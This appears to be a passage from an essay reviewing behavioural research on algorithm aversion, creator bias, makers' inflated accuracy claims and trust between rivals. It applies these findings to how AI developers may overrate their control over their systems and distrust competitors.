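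These studies predict that builders will rely on a model more readily than users will, because builders have more control over it. That would be reasonable if their willingness depended on how much control they really had. The second study gives some reason to doubt this, because people with a fifth of the control were almost as willing. If builders are similar, they might feel nearly as comfortable with a system they can correct only slightly as with one they can correct completely. Their confidence would then give them little warning that they were gradually losing control.

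However, the researchers tested only adjustments of 2 to 10 places, and the participants had at most a few dollars at stake. An engineer responsible for a dangerous system has much more reason to ask what a safeguard can do.

### Control over a person

Another experiment in the 2016 paper, with about 2,000 people, is especially useful for the comparison with rivals. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of another forecaster, which was a statistical model for some and a previous participant for others. The researchers told everyone that the other forecaster was wrong by 17.5 places on average. Half of each group could adjust the other forecaster's predictions by up to 5 places, and half could not adjust them.

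| Other forecaster | No adjustment | Adjustment of up to 5 places |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 21% used the forecasts | 41% used the forecasts |
| Algorithm | 46% used the forecasts | 69% used the forecasts |

Giving people control increased their use of a human's forecasts about as much as it increased their use of the algorithm's, so the appeal of control has little to do with machines in particular.

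The builders Harari describes compare a machine they can adjust with a person they cannot. In this experiment, that comparison gave 69 percent for the machine and 21 percent for the person, a gap of 48 points. When people had the same control over both forecasters, the gap was only 25 to 28 points, so unequal control accounted for nearly half of the machine's advantage. The exact proportion applies only to this task, but the experiment suggests that builders would be more willing to depend on a rival if they had some control over its conduct, such as through an enforceable agreement.

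People still preferred the algorithm to a stranger whose forecasts had the same stated error.

### When people take a machine's advice over a person's

Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Besides the photograph experiment, they tested it on forecasts of where songs would place in the American pop chart, where the average weight was 0.37 for advice from "an algorithm" and 0.21 for advice from other people. They even found it when participants predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, with weights of 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for people.

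Before the result of the attraction experiment was public, 119 researchers who study judgment and decision-making tried to predict it, with a chance of a $100 prize for accuracy. On average, they expected people to favor human advice by 0.14. People actually favored the algorithm, by a slightly smaller margin.

In another experiment, participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus in the airline task. In one group, 88 percent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while in the other, 66 percent chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but participants were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent aversion to machines is therefore due to people's confidence in their own judgment.

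This is consistent with the studies of algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues did not show participants how the algorithm had performed, and most of Dietvorst's participants were willing to bet on the model before they saw it fail. In the bonus experiment, participants knew only that the model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts". Builders probably think of their own systems in similar terms. Based on the experiment, we would expect them to favor their AI's judgment over an outsider's by a wide margin and over their own by a narrower one, other things being equal.

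Even people who appreciate algorithms can rely on them too little. In a follow-up experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person picked at random from the same 314. Participants would have been most accurate if they had simply adopted the algorithm's answer, but on average they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

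In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose algorithms that were better than the participants, so the usual mistake was to trust the machine too little. The worry about builders is that they trust their machines too much. Because deferring to the algorithm almost always helped, these experiments cannot show whether people would stop deferring when they should.

### Experts

Logg's last main experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source,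 and as a result their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

Experts in other fields also resist using algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31 percent used algorithms when making clinical predictions. If builders behaved like these experts, they would often overrule their systems and trust their own judgment more.

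But the national security staff and the psychologists were experts in the subject of the forecast, and the algorithm was a competitor. AI developers are experts in the machine, so when it beats them at programming, that is a professional success as well as a threat. They may accept this more easily than a psychologist accepts a formula that diagnoses patients better.

The experiments offer only limited and conflicting evidence about how technical expertise affects trust in algorithms. In the photograph experiment, people who were better with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, though the relationship was weak. In the experiment with the professionals, people who said they knew well what an algorithm was took less advice from both the algorithm and people. So it is unclear whether an engineer's knowledge makes AI's answers more or less persuasive.

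### What the combined evidence shows

By 2025, several teams had combined the results of many experiments in meta-analyses. These express each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Here a positive number means people preferred AI, and a negative number means they preferred humans.

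Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for attention to someone's individual circumstances. When both were true, people preferred AI, with an effect size of 0.27. Otherwise they preferred humans, with an effect size of 0.50. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud and sorting large sets of data, but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

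The two conditions leave much of the variation between studies unexplained. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues estimate that when both conditions hold, 80 percent of new studies would give a result between −0.14 and 0.67. A negative result means that people preferred humans, so some studies should find this even then. The analysis includes articles only up to 2022, so it offers almost no evidence about how people respond to current AI models.

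In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 effects from two decades of experiments with 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of −0.21. The aversion shrank over time, especially in judgments of AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments had exaggerated it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, likewise report a small and decreasing reluctance in 287 effects from more than 119,000 people. The three analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

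Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated AI more when it was a physical robot than when it was only software, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses. Both findings are averages over very different tasks and machines, so they are a poor guide to any particular case.

A newer experiment fits the downward trend. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to economic questions and received varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favor the human answers, even though some questions were matters of opinion.

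The two conditions in Qin's analysis predict that builders will prefer AI for technical work, because builders have a high opinion of what their systems can do and finding a bug in a program does not depend on anyone's personal circumstances. The preference should also grow as the systems improve. But the disappearance of an aversion to AI gives no reason to expect the general public, let alone builders, to trust a superintelligent system with humanity's future.

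### How much of this applies to builders

The biggest difference between these experiments and a builder's situation is what people trust the machine to do. A model that predicts exam results has no aims, so it can be wrong but cannot deceive anyone, and participants soon find out how wrong it was. Nearly all of this research therefore concerns what Everett and colleagues call performance trust, rather than the moral trust at issue in Harari's question.

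Vanneste and Puranam (2024), cited by Li and colleagues, found that people hold AI to higher standards of trust when they see it as an agent rather than a tool. Frontier AI companies now build agents, so experiments with simple forecasting models may overstate how readily people would trust these companies' products.

The people being doubted also differ. The strangers in these experiments were fellow participants with no reason to mislead anyone, and people doubted only their skill. AI builders doubt that their rivals will show restraint, which depends on motives and on the pressure companies put on each other. We can't infer how strong that distrust is from a preference for an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's.

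Builders see many of their system's errors and also have a great deal of control over it, so the conflict between these two influences is the part of this research that applies best to them. The experiments suggest that control is the stronger influence. In the business school study, where people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, only 24 percent of those who had seen its errors chose it. In the later study, where people could adjust the forecasts, more than 80 percent used the model after learning its average error. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and people in the later study didn't watch the model make one mistake after another. Still, it suggests that a builder could know a system's faults in detail and remain willing to rely on it.

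The setting in which people use an algorithm also matters. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was a modest 0.23, but changes to the setting had an effect of 0.55. They suggest that one promising method is to tell people how many others have found the algorithm useful. Staff at an AI company often hear from customers and colleagues that their system is useful.

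Researchers could test the most worrying prediction directly by showing AI developers several systems with the same record of failures but different safeguards, and asking which they would be willing to deploy. The safeguards could range from a reliable off switch to one that works only some of the time. If the developers' answers depended on how well the safeguards worked, their confidence would be better founded than that of the participants who settled for an adjustment of 2 places. If their answers barely changed with the safeguards, the assurance that "we can always correct it" would be a poor reason to believe them.

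Such a test would still leave out the effect of having built the algorithm oneself. Participants in these experiments judged an algorithm that someone else had built, and Dietvorst and colleagues list a forecaster's role in building the algorithm among the influences they did not explore. People who have spent years on a system may forgive its errors simply because it is theirs.

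## Do people overrate what they have made themselves?

People often value something more because they made it or helped make it. If AI developers share this bias, they may judge their own systems too kindly, even though they know those systems' faults better than anyone.

Consumer psychologists have measured how much extra people will pay for things they made, while medical and forensic researchers have compared the accuracy that makers report for their tools with the accuracy that outsiders find. The first kind of evidence measures attachment, which people can feel without misjudging what they made. A woman may refuse to part with a lamp she built and still know that its wiring is dangerous.

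### What people will pay for their own work

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) named the bias after the Swedish company whose furniture customers assemble at home. They gave each of 52 students a plain black IKEA storage box. Some had to assemble it, while others received it assembled and could inspect it. Everyone then bid for their box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Under these rules, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the box is worth to them. Those who had assembled the box bid $0.78 on average, and the others bid $0.48.

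In another experiment, people in a student center folded paper frogs and cranes and bid an average of $0.23 for their own work. Other people bid $0.05 for the same frogs and cranes, and $0.27 for ones that experienced folders had made. The makers may only have wanted a souvenir, but 14 more students who folded cranes bid $0.19 for their own and guessed that the average student at their university would bid $0.21. They apparently thought that their cranes were good and that others would agree. The sample is tiny, but this result has the most troubling implications for AI, because people who don't know they have a bias cannot correct for it.

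Norton and colleagues then had 118 students, working in pairs, bid against their partners for small Lego models.

| What the student had done | Bid for own model | Bid for partner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Received it already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and taken it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Students who had built a model bid twice as much for it as for their partner's. If anything, they bid more for the partner's model than students in the other groups did, so they were not undervaluing it. This kind of creator bias could help explain why builders trust their own AI, but not why they distrust their competitors.

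Finishing the work seems to matter. In the last experiment, 39 students assembled storage boxes, but some had to stop before the last two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46 and the others bid $0.59, although they had all the parts and could easily have completed the box at home. If the same holds for AI developers, they should find it fairly easy to give up on a model that never worked properly, and the bias would be stronger for a model they regard as a success.

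### Effort, competence and ownership

Norton and colleagues think the effect has two causes that work together. People tend to value what they have put effort into, perhaps to justify the effort to themselves, and completing a task makes them feel competent. *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) develops the point about competence. Ownership might also explain the effect, since people generally value an object more once they feel it is theirs. Norton and colleagues doubt that ownership or handling is enough, because students who built a Lego model and then took it apart bid less for it than students who only built one, despite spending longer with it.

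Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010), in *The "I Designed It Myself" Effect in Mass Customization*, separated authorship from several other reasons people might value what they make. Business students bid on college T-shirts that all had the same design. One group only saw the T-shirt on a poster and bid €4.75 on average. A second group spent about 23 minutes copying the design with an online tool, then bid €6.85 for the T-shirt they had made. A third group did the same copying but had to bid on the T-shirt from the poster, and offered €5.26, which was not reliably different from the first group's bids. Familiarity with the design or a good mood after the task would have raised the third group's bids too, so the second group must have bid more because the T-shirt was their own work, even though they had only copied the design.

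In another of the experiments, 116 students bid on having a design printed on a pair of skis. They offered €74.42 for their own design and €45.89 for one they had chosen from 28 professional designs. They also liked their own designs better, but the pride they reported helped explain the higher bids even after the researchers accounted for taste. Enjoyment may also contribute. *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products* (Franke and Schreier, 2010) found that when 186 people designed scarves and bid on them, those who had enjoyed the process bid more, even after accounting for how well the scarf suited them.

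Two other results from Franke and colleagues suggest when AI developers might be most biased. Students who could design a watch face however they liked bid €30.34 for it, while those who could only choose from a menu bid €19.21. Copying a T-shirt design raised bids by €4.90 when the design was attractive, but by only €1.94 when it was mediocre. Developers have much freedom in how they train a model, and some of their models are very capable. If they respond as the students did, they will be most partial to their most capable systems, which could also do the most harm.

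*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 45 studies of the IKEA effect and found that people valued products more when they had made them themselves, with an average effect of *d* = 0.57. Several checks suggested that researchers had left weak results unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.38. At that size, the average maker would value a product more than about 65 percent of non-makers do. The bias is real but modest, and it varied widely between studies.

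Pelled also found that the effect was larger in studies where making the product gave people a stronger sense of ownership. Only four of the studies in Pelled's analysis measured how people felt about themselves, too few to tell whether feeling competent contributes to the effect. Pelled suspects that effort may matter mainly because it makes a thing feel like one's own. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) also points to ownership.

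Which explanation is right determines whose judgment to worry about in AI. If effort causes the bias, it should be worst among the engineers who worked longest on a model. If ownership is enough, executives and investors who wrote no code could have it too. And if the bias comes from people protecting their sense of competence, they may find it especially hard to accept evidence that their safety methods have failed.

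### Software, teams and outside ideas

Developing AI is very different from making a storage box. The closest study in Pelled's collection is an experiment with 80 people and a mobile app (Fink and Geldman, 2017). People who had built the app would not pay more for it than those who had not, and people would pay less if they had to design it themselves. Across the digital products that Pelled covered, people clearly valued a product more for having made it when they could customize it (an effect of 0.63), but the effect was smaller and uncertain when they could not (0.29). Even so, tasks such as customizing a playlist on a website are very different from training a frontier model.

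In the experiments on adjustable forecasts, people were more willing to use a model if they could change its answers. These experiments come closer to AI in one respect. Participants helped make the final forecast and may have come to see it as partly theirs. But they may simply have liked having control, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Hundreds of people may work on one AI model, and Norton and colleagues suggest that shared work could dilute each person's attachment to the product. This is only a conjecture, and a study of children in two societies provides some evidence against it. The children valued a toy they had assembled over an identical copy, and working with others rather than alone made no difference. But a pair of children assembling a toy is not much like a company, and employees are also paid, which gives them less need to justify the effort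 to themselves.

Research on engineering teams has examined a related bias against other people's ideas, which managers call "not invented here". Katz and Allen's 1982 study of 50 research and development groups defined it as the tendency of a stable group to believe it has a monopoly of knowledge in its field, and so to reject new ideas from outsiders. Performance rose with members' average time together up to about a year and a half, then leveled off, and had clearly declined by five years. Katz and Allen attributed the decline to less communication with important outside sources. They did not assign people to groups at random, so other differences between old and new groups may have contributed.

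This bias would be a problem for Amodei's race to the top, in which companies adopt one another's safety methods. It could also lead a company to dismiss an outsider's warning about its model. But AI companies often hire from one another, and new employees bring outside ideas. The risk would therefore be greatest in long-standing teams with little turnover.

### Valuing a system and believing it is safe

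The students' bids of $0.78 for a storage box show how much they wanted it, but bids don't measure whether people would trust an object with their safety.

People can value something they made without trusting it. A man who has spent ten years restoring an old car may turn down every offer for it, yet refuse to let his children ride in it because he knows where the rust is. Makers see defects that buyers miss, so an AI developer could be very proud of a model and still be among the first to say that it should not have access to the internet.

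Still, attachment could affect beliefs about safety indirectly. Someone who values a system highly has more to lose by concluding that it is dangerous, and may demand stronger evidence of danger than they would for a stranger's system. The people who folded clumsy paper cranes expected others to pay as much for them as they would themselves, which suggests that pride can affect beliefs about quality as well as feelings. But we can't tell from either point how large the effect on a safety judgment would be.

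The T-shirt experiment could be adapted to test for creator bias about safety. Engineers would fine-tune copies of the same model in the same way, so that the copies behaved identically. Some would then estimate how often their own copy would disobey an instruction, and others would estimate this for a copy they believed a colleague had made. Lower estimates for one's own copy would be evidence of creator bias that pride of possession could not explain.

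### When designers test their own instruments

The second body of evidence is closer to the situation of AI builders because it concerns professionals and the accuracy of working tools. It shows how much to trust a maker's test results, but it does not measure what anyone felt about a tool.

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use standard tools to judge how likely a person is to become violent or commit another crime. An assessor scores the person on a list of risk factors and places them in a category such as low, moderate or high risk. The designers of these tools often help test them, and may gain from good results by selling manuals and training or appearing as expert witnesses.

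Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, gathered 83 studies of nine common instruments, covering 30,165 people in 104 samples. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (odds that the instrument flags someone who later offends) ÷ (odds that it flags someone who does not)

A useless instrument scores 1. Studies with a designer among the authors averaged 6.22, and independent studies averaged 3.08.

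The designers' odds ratio is twice as high, but their instruments did not necessarily catch twice as many offenders. Suppose an instrument flags half of the people who never offend. It would flag about 75 percent of those who do offend if its odds ratio were 3.08, and about 86 percent if it were the designers' 6.22. The difference still matters when a person's liberty depends on the result.

The finding is also less secure than it first appears. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' own studies. The main analysis counted people at moderate risk as high-risk, and when Singh and colleagues counted them as low-risk instead, they found no clear difference between designers and independent researchers. Counting the instruments' translators as designers also weakened the result. After adjustment for the type of offense and the age and ethnicity of the people assessed, the evidence for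 an effect of authorship was borderline.

Earlier reviews had disagreed. Blair and colleagues found that results for three of the instruments differed depending on who ran the study, while Harris, Rice and Quinsey, and a master's thesis by Guy, found similar results whoever ran it. Harris and his coauthors had helped to design two of the instruments they reviewed, and designers of other instruments had supervised Guy's thesis. Singh and colleagues fault the statistics in both. Creator bias may have affected the reviews themselves, but three reviews are too few to establish that.

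None of the 25 original studies with a designer or translator among the authors included a statement disclosing that interest, even though 6 of the 16 journals asked authors to declare such conflicts.

### Medical prediction models

Doctors use similar models to predict illness and death. A common measure of their accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the predicted outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

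In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015), Siontis and colleagues followed up 127 newly published models and found external validations for only 32, meaning tests on patients other than those used to develop the model. The models were also worse at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients in these tests than in the original studies.

The typical drop can be small. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* reports a median drop of 0.029 on essentially the same scale, although one model lost 0.290 and others improved slightly. But 22 of the 32 validations in that review appeared in the study that introduced the model, so many were not independent checks, and 81 of the 101 models had no external validation.

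Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, provides a better comparison because it made several models and many hospitals tested them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's own figures with the results of 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

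| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition will worsen | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Patient will miss an appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The outside figure for intensive care comes from a single study, and the one for missed appointments from two.

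The best-known failure is Epic's first sepsis model, which was released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where its AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged only 33 percent of patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

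In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which addressed several criticisms of the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, and the outside researchers found values from 0.82 to 0.92. This time Epic's figure was about right, and too low for some sites.

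The second version still has serious limits. When set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, it was right about only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients. The test excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases because the researchers followed Epic's advice to leave out some patients in their first hour of care. Still, a maker's claims are not always inflated. Epic revised the model after outsiders found specific faults, and its next estimate of the model's performance held up.

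### Why makers' figures come out too high

A gap between the maker's figure and an outsider's does not prove that the maker was biased, because designers may get better results by using their instruments properly. They know the manual and may train assessors more carefully. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between assessors explained the gap, but many studies did not report these details. This explanation is weaker for Epic's models, because the software calculates the scores automatically.

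Makers may also test a tool on the people it suits best. Most of the instruments in the review by Singh and colleagues were meant to predict violent offenses. Nine of the 12 designers' samples looked only at those offenses, compared with 39 of the 92 independent samples. Results can also vary by hospital. In outside tests, scores for Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When Wong and colleagues ran the old version alongside the new one, the old version scored as high as 0.84 in one health system, so Epic's original claim was achievable in some settings.

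A further cause is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of the data used to build it. For example, a betting system designed around last season's football results will do well on those results but may fail next season. *Predicting recurrent atrial fibrillation after catheter ablation* notes that overestimates are more likely when there are few cases for each factor that the developers consider. The first sepsis model had a related problem. It used antibiotic prescriptions as a warning sign, so it was partly detecting patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

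Selective publication is harder to call innocent. A designer who doesn't publish a disappointing study may sincerely think it was flawed, but the published record will still be too favorable. Singh and colleagues could not test this properly because only two of the designers' samples came from sources other than journals.

The Epic figures are some evidence that bias alone doesn't explain the gaps between the company's claims and outside results. Epic had much the same commercial interest in all six models, yet two of its claims were within 0.01 of the outside result, while others were off by more than 0.1. Bias might have raised all the figures a little, but something else must explain why some were so much further off than others, most likely the data and the design of the tests.

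The research gives good reason to discount the figures makers report, and weaker reason to think that makers' feelings about their work inflate those figures. The cause hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy a model, but it matters more for deciding how to fix the problem. An honest developer can correct much of the overfitting by testing on fresh data. If the cause is pride or commercial interest, someone who has no stake in the result and is free to publish it should do the testing.

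AI companies also test their own models, so they could face all of these problems. A company may try many versions of a model and release the one with the best safety score. Some of that version's advantage will be luck, so its score will tend to be too good even if everyone is impartial. The developers may also have used similar tests to guide training, in which case a high score is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

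However, safety is harder to check than medical accuracy. A hospital learns within days which patients had sepsis, and can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that an immediate outside test may be unnecessary if the developers had a large dataset representative of the patients the model was meant for. Nobody has such data for superintelligence. If estimates become unreliable when there are few cases to learn from, they will be least reliable for a disaster that has never happened. An independent tester would not be attached to the system, but would have no more cases than its makers.

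## Why do people distrust rivals, and do machines escape that distrust?

When AI builders say that competitors would not slow down, they are predicting how other people would respond to being trusted. Economists and psychologists have spent thirty years testing such predictions, mostly in games for small sums of money. In many of these games, strangers are more trustworthy than people expect. People have better reason to distrust rival groups, because groups compete harder than individuals do. Whether people trust a machine more than a person depends a good deal on how researchers set up the choice.

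### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the best-known of these games in 1995. Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The first can send any part of that money to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to send back, if anything. They play only once and never learn each other's names, so neither can build a reputation or take revenge.

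Suppose the first player sends $6. The second receives $18 and has $28. If the second player returns $9, the first finishes with $13 and the second with $19, so both have gained. If the second player returns nothing, the first finishes with $4 and the second with $28. A purely selfish second player would always return nothing. A first player who expected this would send nothing, and both would end with $10.

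Most people don't play that way. In the original experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and the average was $5.16, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the paper. They lost an average of $0.50. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned more than their partner had sent, and 12 returned $1 or nothing.

Berg and her colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a report on how the earlier players had behaved. First players sent about as much as before, but second players returned more, so first players now made an average profit of $1.10 by sending money. The evidence for the higher repayments was fairly weak, but the finding that people send money to strangers is very well established. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined results from 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants in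 total.

A player who sends money loses it if the other player returns none, so the game comes close to measuring trust. But people may also send money out of generosity or politeness, even when they doubt they will get any back.

### What people expect of strangers

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning used a simpler version of the game to separate what people expect from what they do. The first player has $5 and must either keep it or hand it all over. If they hand it over, it becomes $20, and the second player either gives back $10 or keeps everything. The researchers also asked people how likely they thought their partner was to give money back, and what chance of winning they would need before betting $5 in a lottery that paid $10. The table shows the averages from two studies, as reported in *Trust versus Rationality* by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer.

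| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that a partner would give money back | 45% | 59% |
| Partners who did give money back | 79% | 90% |
| Chance of winning needed to enter the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| First players who handed over their money | 64% | 56% |

People underestimated their partners by more than 30 percentage points. They also handed over money more often than their own answers justified. Given what they expected of their partners and the odds they wanted in a lottery, only 30 percent should have done so. Dunning and colleagues think many handed it over because keeping it would have insulted the partner. People who said that refusing would make them feel tense or guilty were the most likely to hand it over.

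Senior bankers, like students, are too pessimistic about whether others will repay trust. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that researchers ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank. In every seminar, the managers underestimated how many people would repay trust by at least 15 percent. Senior bankers resemble the head of an AI company more than undergraduates do, but they were judging players in an anonymous game, not competitors in their own industry.

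How trustworthy strangers are depends on the game. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports one in which only 9 of 31 second players, or 29 percent, rewarded trust. A second player who betrayed the first took $22 instead of $15, and the first player still received $8, only $2 less than playing safe would have paid. Betrayal may have been easier to excuse when it did so little harm. Someone who assumed that three-quarters of people repay trust would have been far off. A rival's likely behavior depends on what it would gain by cheating, so builders cannot predict it from a general view of human nature.

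### Why distrust is hard to correct

Adults misjudge other people badly despite dealing with them all their lives. Fetchenhauer and colleagues attribute this to one-sided feedback. People who trust a cheat usually find out, but people who refuse to trust an honest person rarely learn what that person would have done. Over the years, they collect far more evidence of trusting too much than of trusting too little.

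Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this explanation by showing participants 56 short videos of people who had played the game. After each video, participants decided whether to trust that person with their money. Some then always learned what the person had done, some learned it only if they had chosen to trust, and some never learned it. All three groups were too pessimistic at first. By the end, those who always got feedback had lost their bias, while the others had not noticed that their suspicion was unwarranted. Paying people for accurate estimates did not stop them from underestimating others' trustworthiness, according to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science.

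An AI company that never slows down is in much the same position as participants who learned nothing unless they trusted. It sees how its rivals behave only while it is racing too, which is poor evidence of how they would respond to restraint. But it gets feedback on its own AI every day. Builders could therefore become surer of their machines than of their rivals simply because they have tested only the machines. Their confidence in today's machines might still be reasonable, but they would have much less evidence for judging their rivals.

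Distrust can also cause the behavior people fear. Fetchenhauer and colleagues argue that people resent suspicion and may see no reason to behave well toward someone who expects the worst of them. They cite a study that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years and found that cynicism and disrespectful treatment each led to more of the other.

Companies can come to distrust each other without personal resentment. If Google's leaders expect OpenAI to race whatever Google does, they have little reason to hold back, so Google races. OpenAI's leaders, who expected this, race too. Both predictions come true, although each company might have held back if it had expected the other to do so. Years of racing therefore cannot show whether the builders were right about each other at the start.

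Builders also have to interpret their rivals' motives, and people are often too suspicious of others' motives. Kruger and Gilovich, in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment* (1999), asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for good and bad results they had produced together, and to guess how others would divide it. Participants overestimated how much others would favor themselves. These experiments concern credit and blame, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would give up profits for safety. They are more relevant to how builders hear one another's public statements, since a rival's account of its own safety record may sound more self-serving than it is.

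### Groups compete harder than individuals

Most of the strangers in these experiments were individuals, while AI builders distrust other companies. Psychologists have compared individuals with groups mainly in the prisoner's dilemma, the game Martin used to describe the AI race. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) is a recent example. In the standard version of its game, each side chose whether to cooperate or compete without knowing the other's choice, and earned credits exchangeable for a reward.

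| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 60, they get 60 | You get 20, they get 80 |
| You compete | You get 80, they get 20 | You get 40, they get 40 |

Each side earns 20 more credits by competing, whatever the other side does. But if both compete, each gets 40 credits instead of the 60 it would have earned if neither had.

The researchers told some of their 398 students that they were playing against another student. They told others that they were in a group of about ten, playing against another group, and that the majority would decide. Every student actually chose alone, and nobody counted the votes. Even so, 69 percent of those who thought they were in a group chose to compete, compared with 43 percent of those playing as individuals. Across all versions of the game, including ones where the sides had unequal power, the figures were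 74 percent for groups and 63 percent for individuals.

This result fits a long line of research. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons of this kind and found that groups generally competed more than individuals. The researchers attribute the difference to fear and greed. Fear means expecting the other side to compete, which makes competing self-defense. Greed means wanting to come out ahead of a side that may be cooperating.

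Researchers can separate the effects of fear and greed by changing the size of each side. A larger opposing group should increase fear, and a larger group of one's own should increase greed. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes earlier work in which one person played against a group of three. The amount of competition fell between the levels for two individuals and for two groups, so both motives seem to matter. *Source of the discontinuity effect* (Winquist and Larson, 2004) likewise found that people compete more when they face a group and when they belong to one, but the evidence for the effect of belonging was stronger. Some of a builder's distrust may therefore come from working for a company, however the rival behaves.

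AI builders usually say they move fast out of fear, because others wouldn't slow down if they did. When Wildschut and Insko asked students for their reasons, those in groups reported more distrust than those acting alone. They also cared more about out-earning the other side, and this wish to win was the only motive that rose and fell with competition throughout the experiment. The side with more power over the payoffs competed 80 percent of the time, and the weaker side 65 percent. The stronger players were keener to win but no more fearful. The link between motives and choices is a correlation, and students may not know their own motives. Still, if the leading AI companies resemble these stronger players, fear of rivals explains only part of their hurry.

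### Answering to one's own side

The chief executive of an AI company answers to directors, employees and investors, and most of them gain if the company wins. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart tested the effect of this kind of pressure in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015). The participants, 236 women at a British university, played a prisoner's dilemma after talking to their opponent over video for a minute. Some belonged to groups of three that would share their winnings, and the rest played for themselves. Half the participants expected to discuss their choices afterward with the people seated on their side of the laboratory. The table shows how often they competed.

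| | Playing as individuals | Playing as group members |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss their choice with their own side | 14% | 50% |
| Expected to leave separately | 17% | 26% |

Group members competed nearly twice as much when they had to explain themselves, but having to do so made no clear difference to individuals. Group members were also more likely to think that their own side wanted them to compete. In a related experiment, Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals did.

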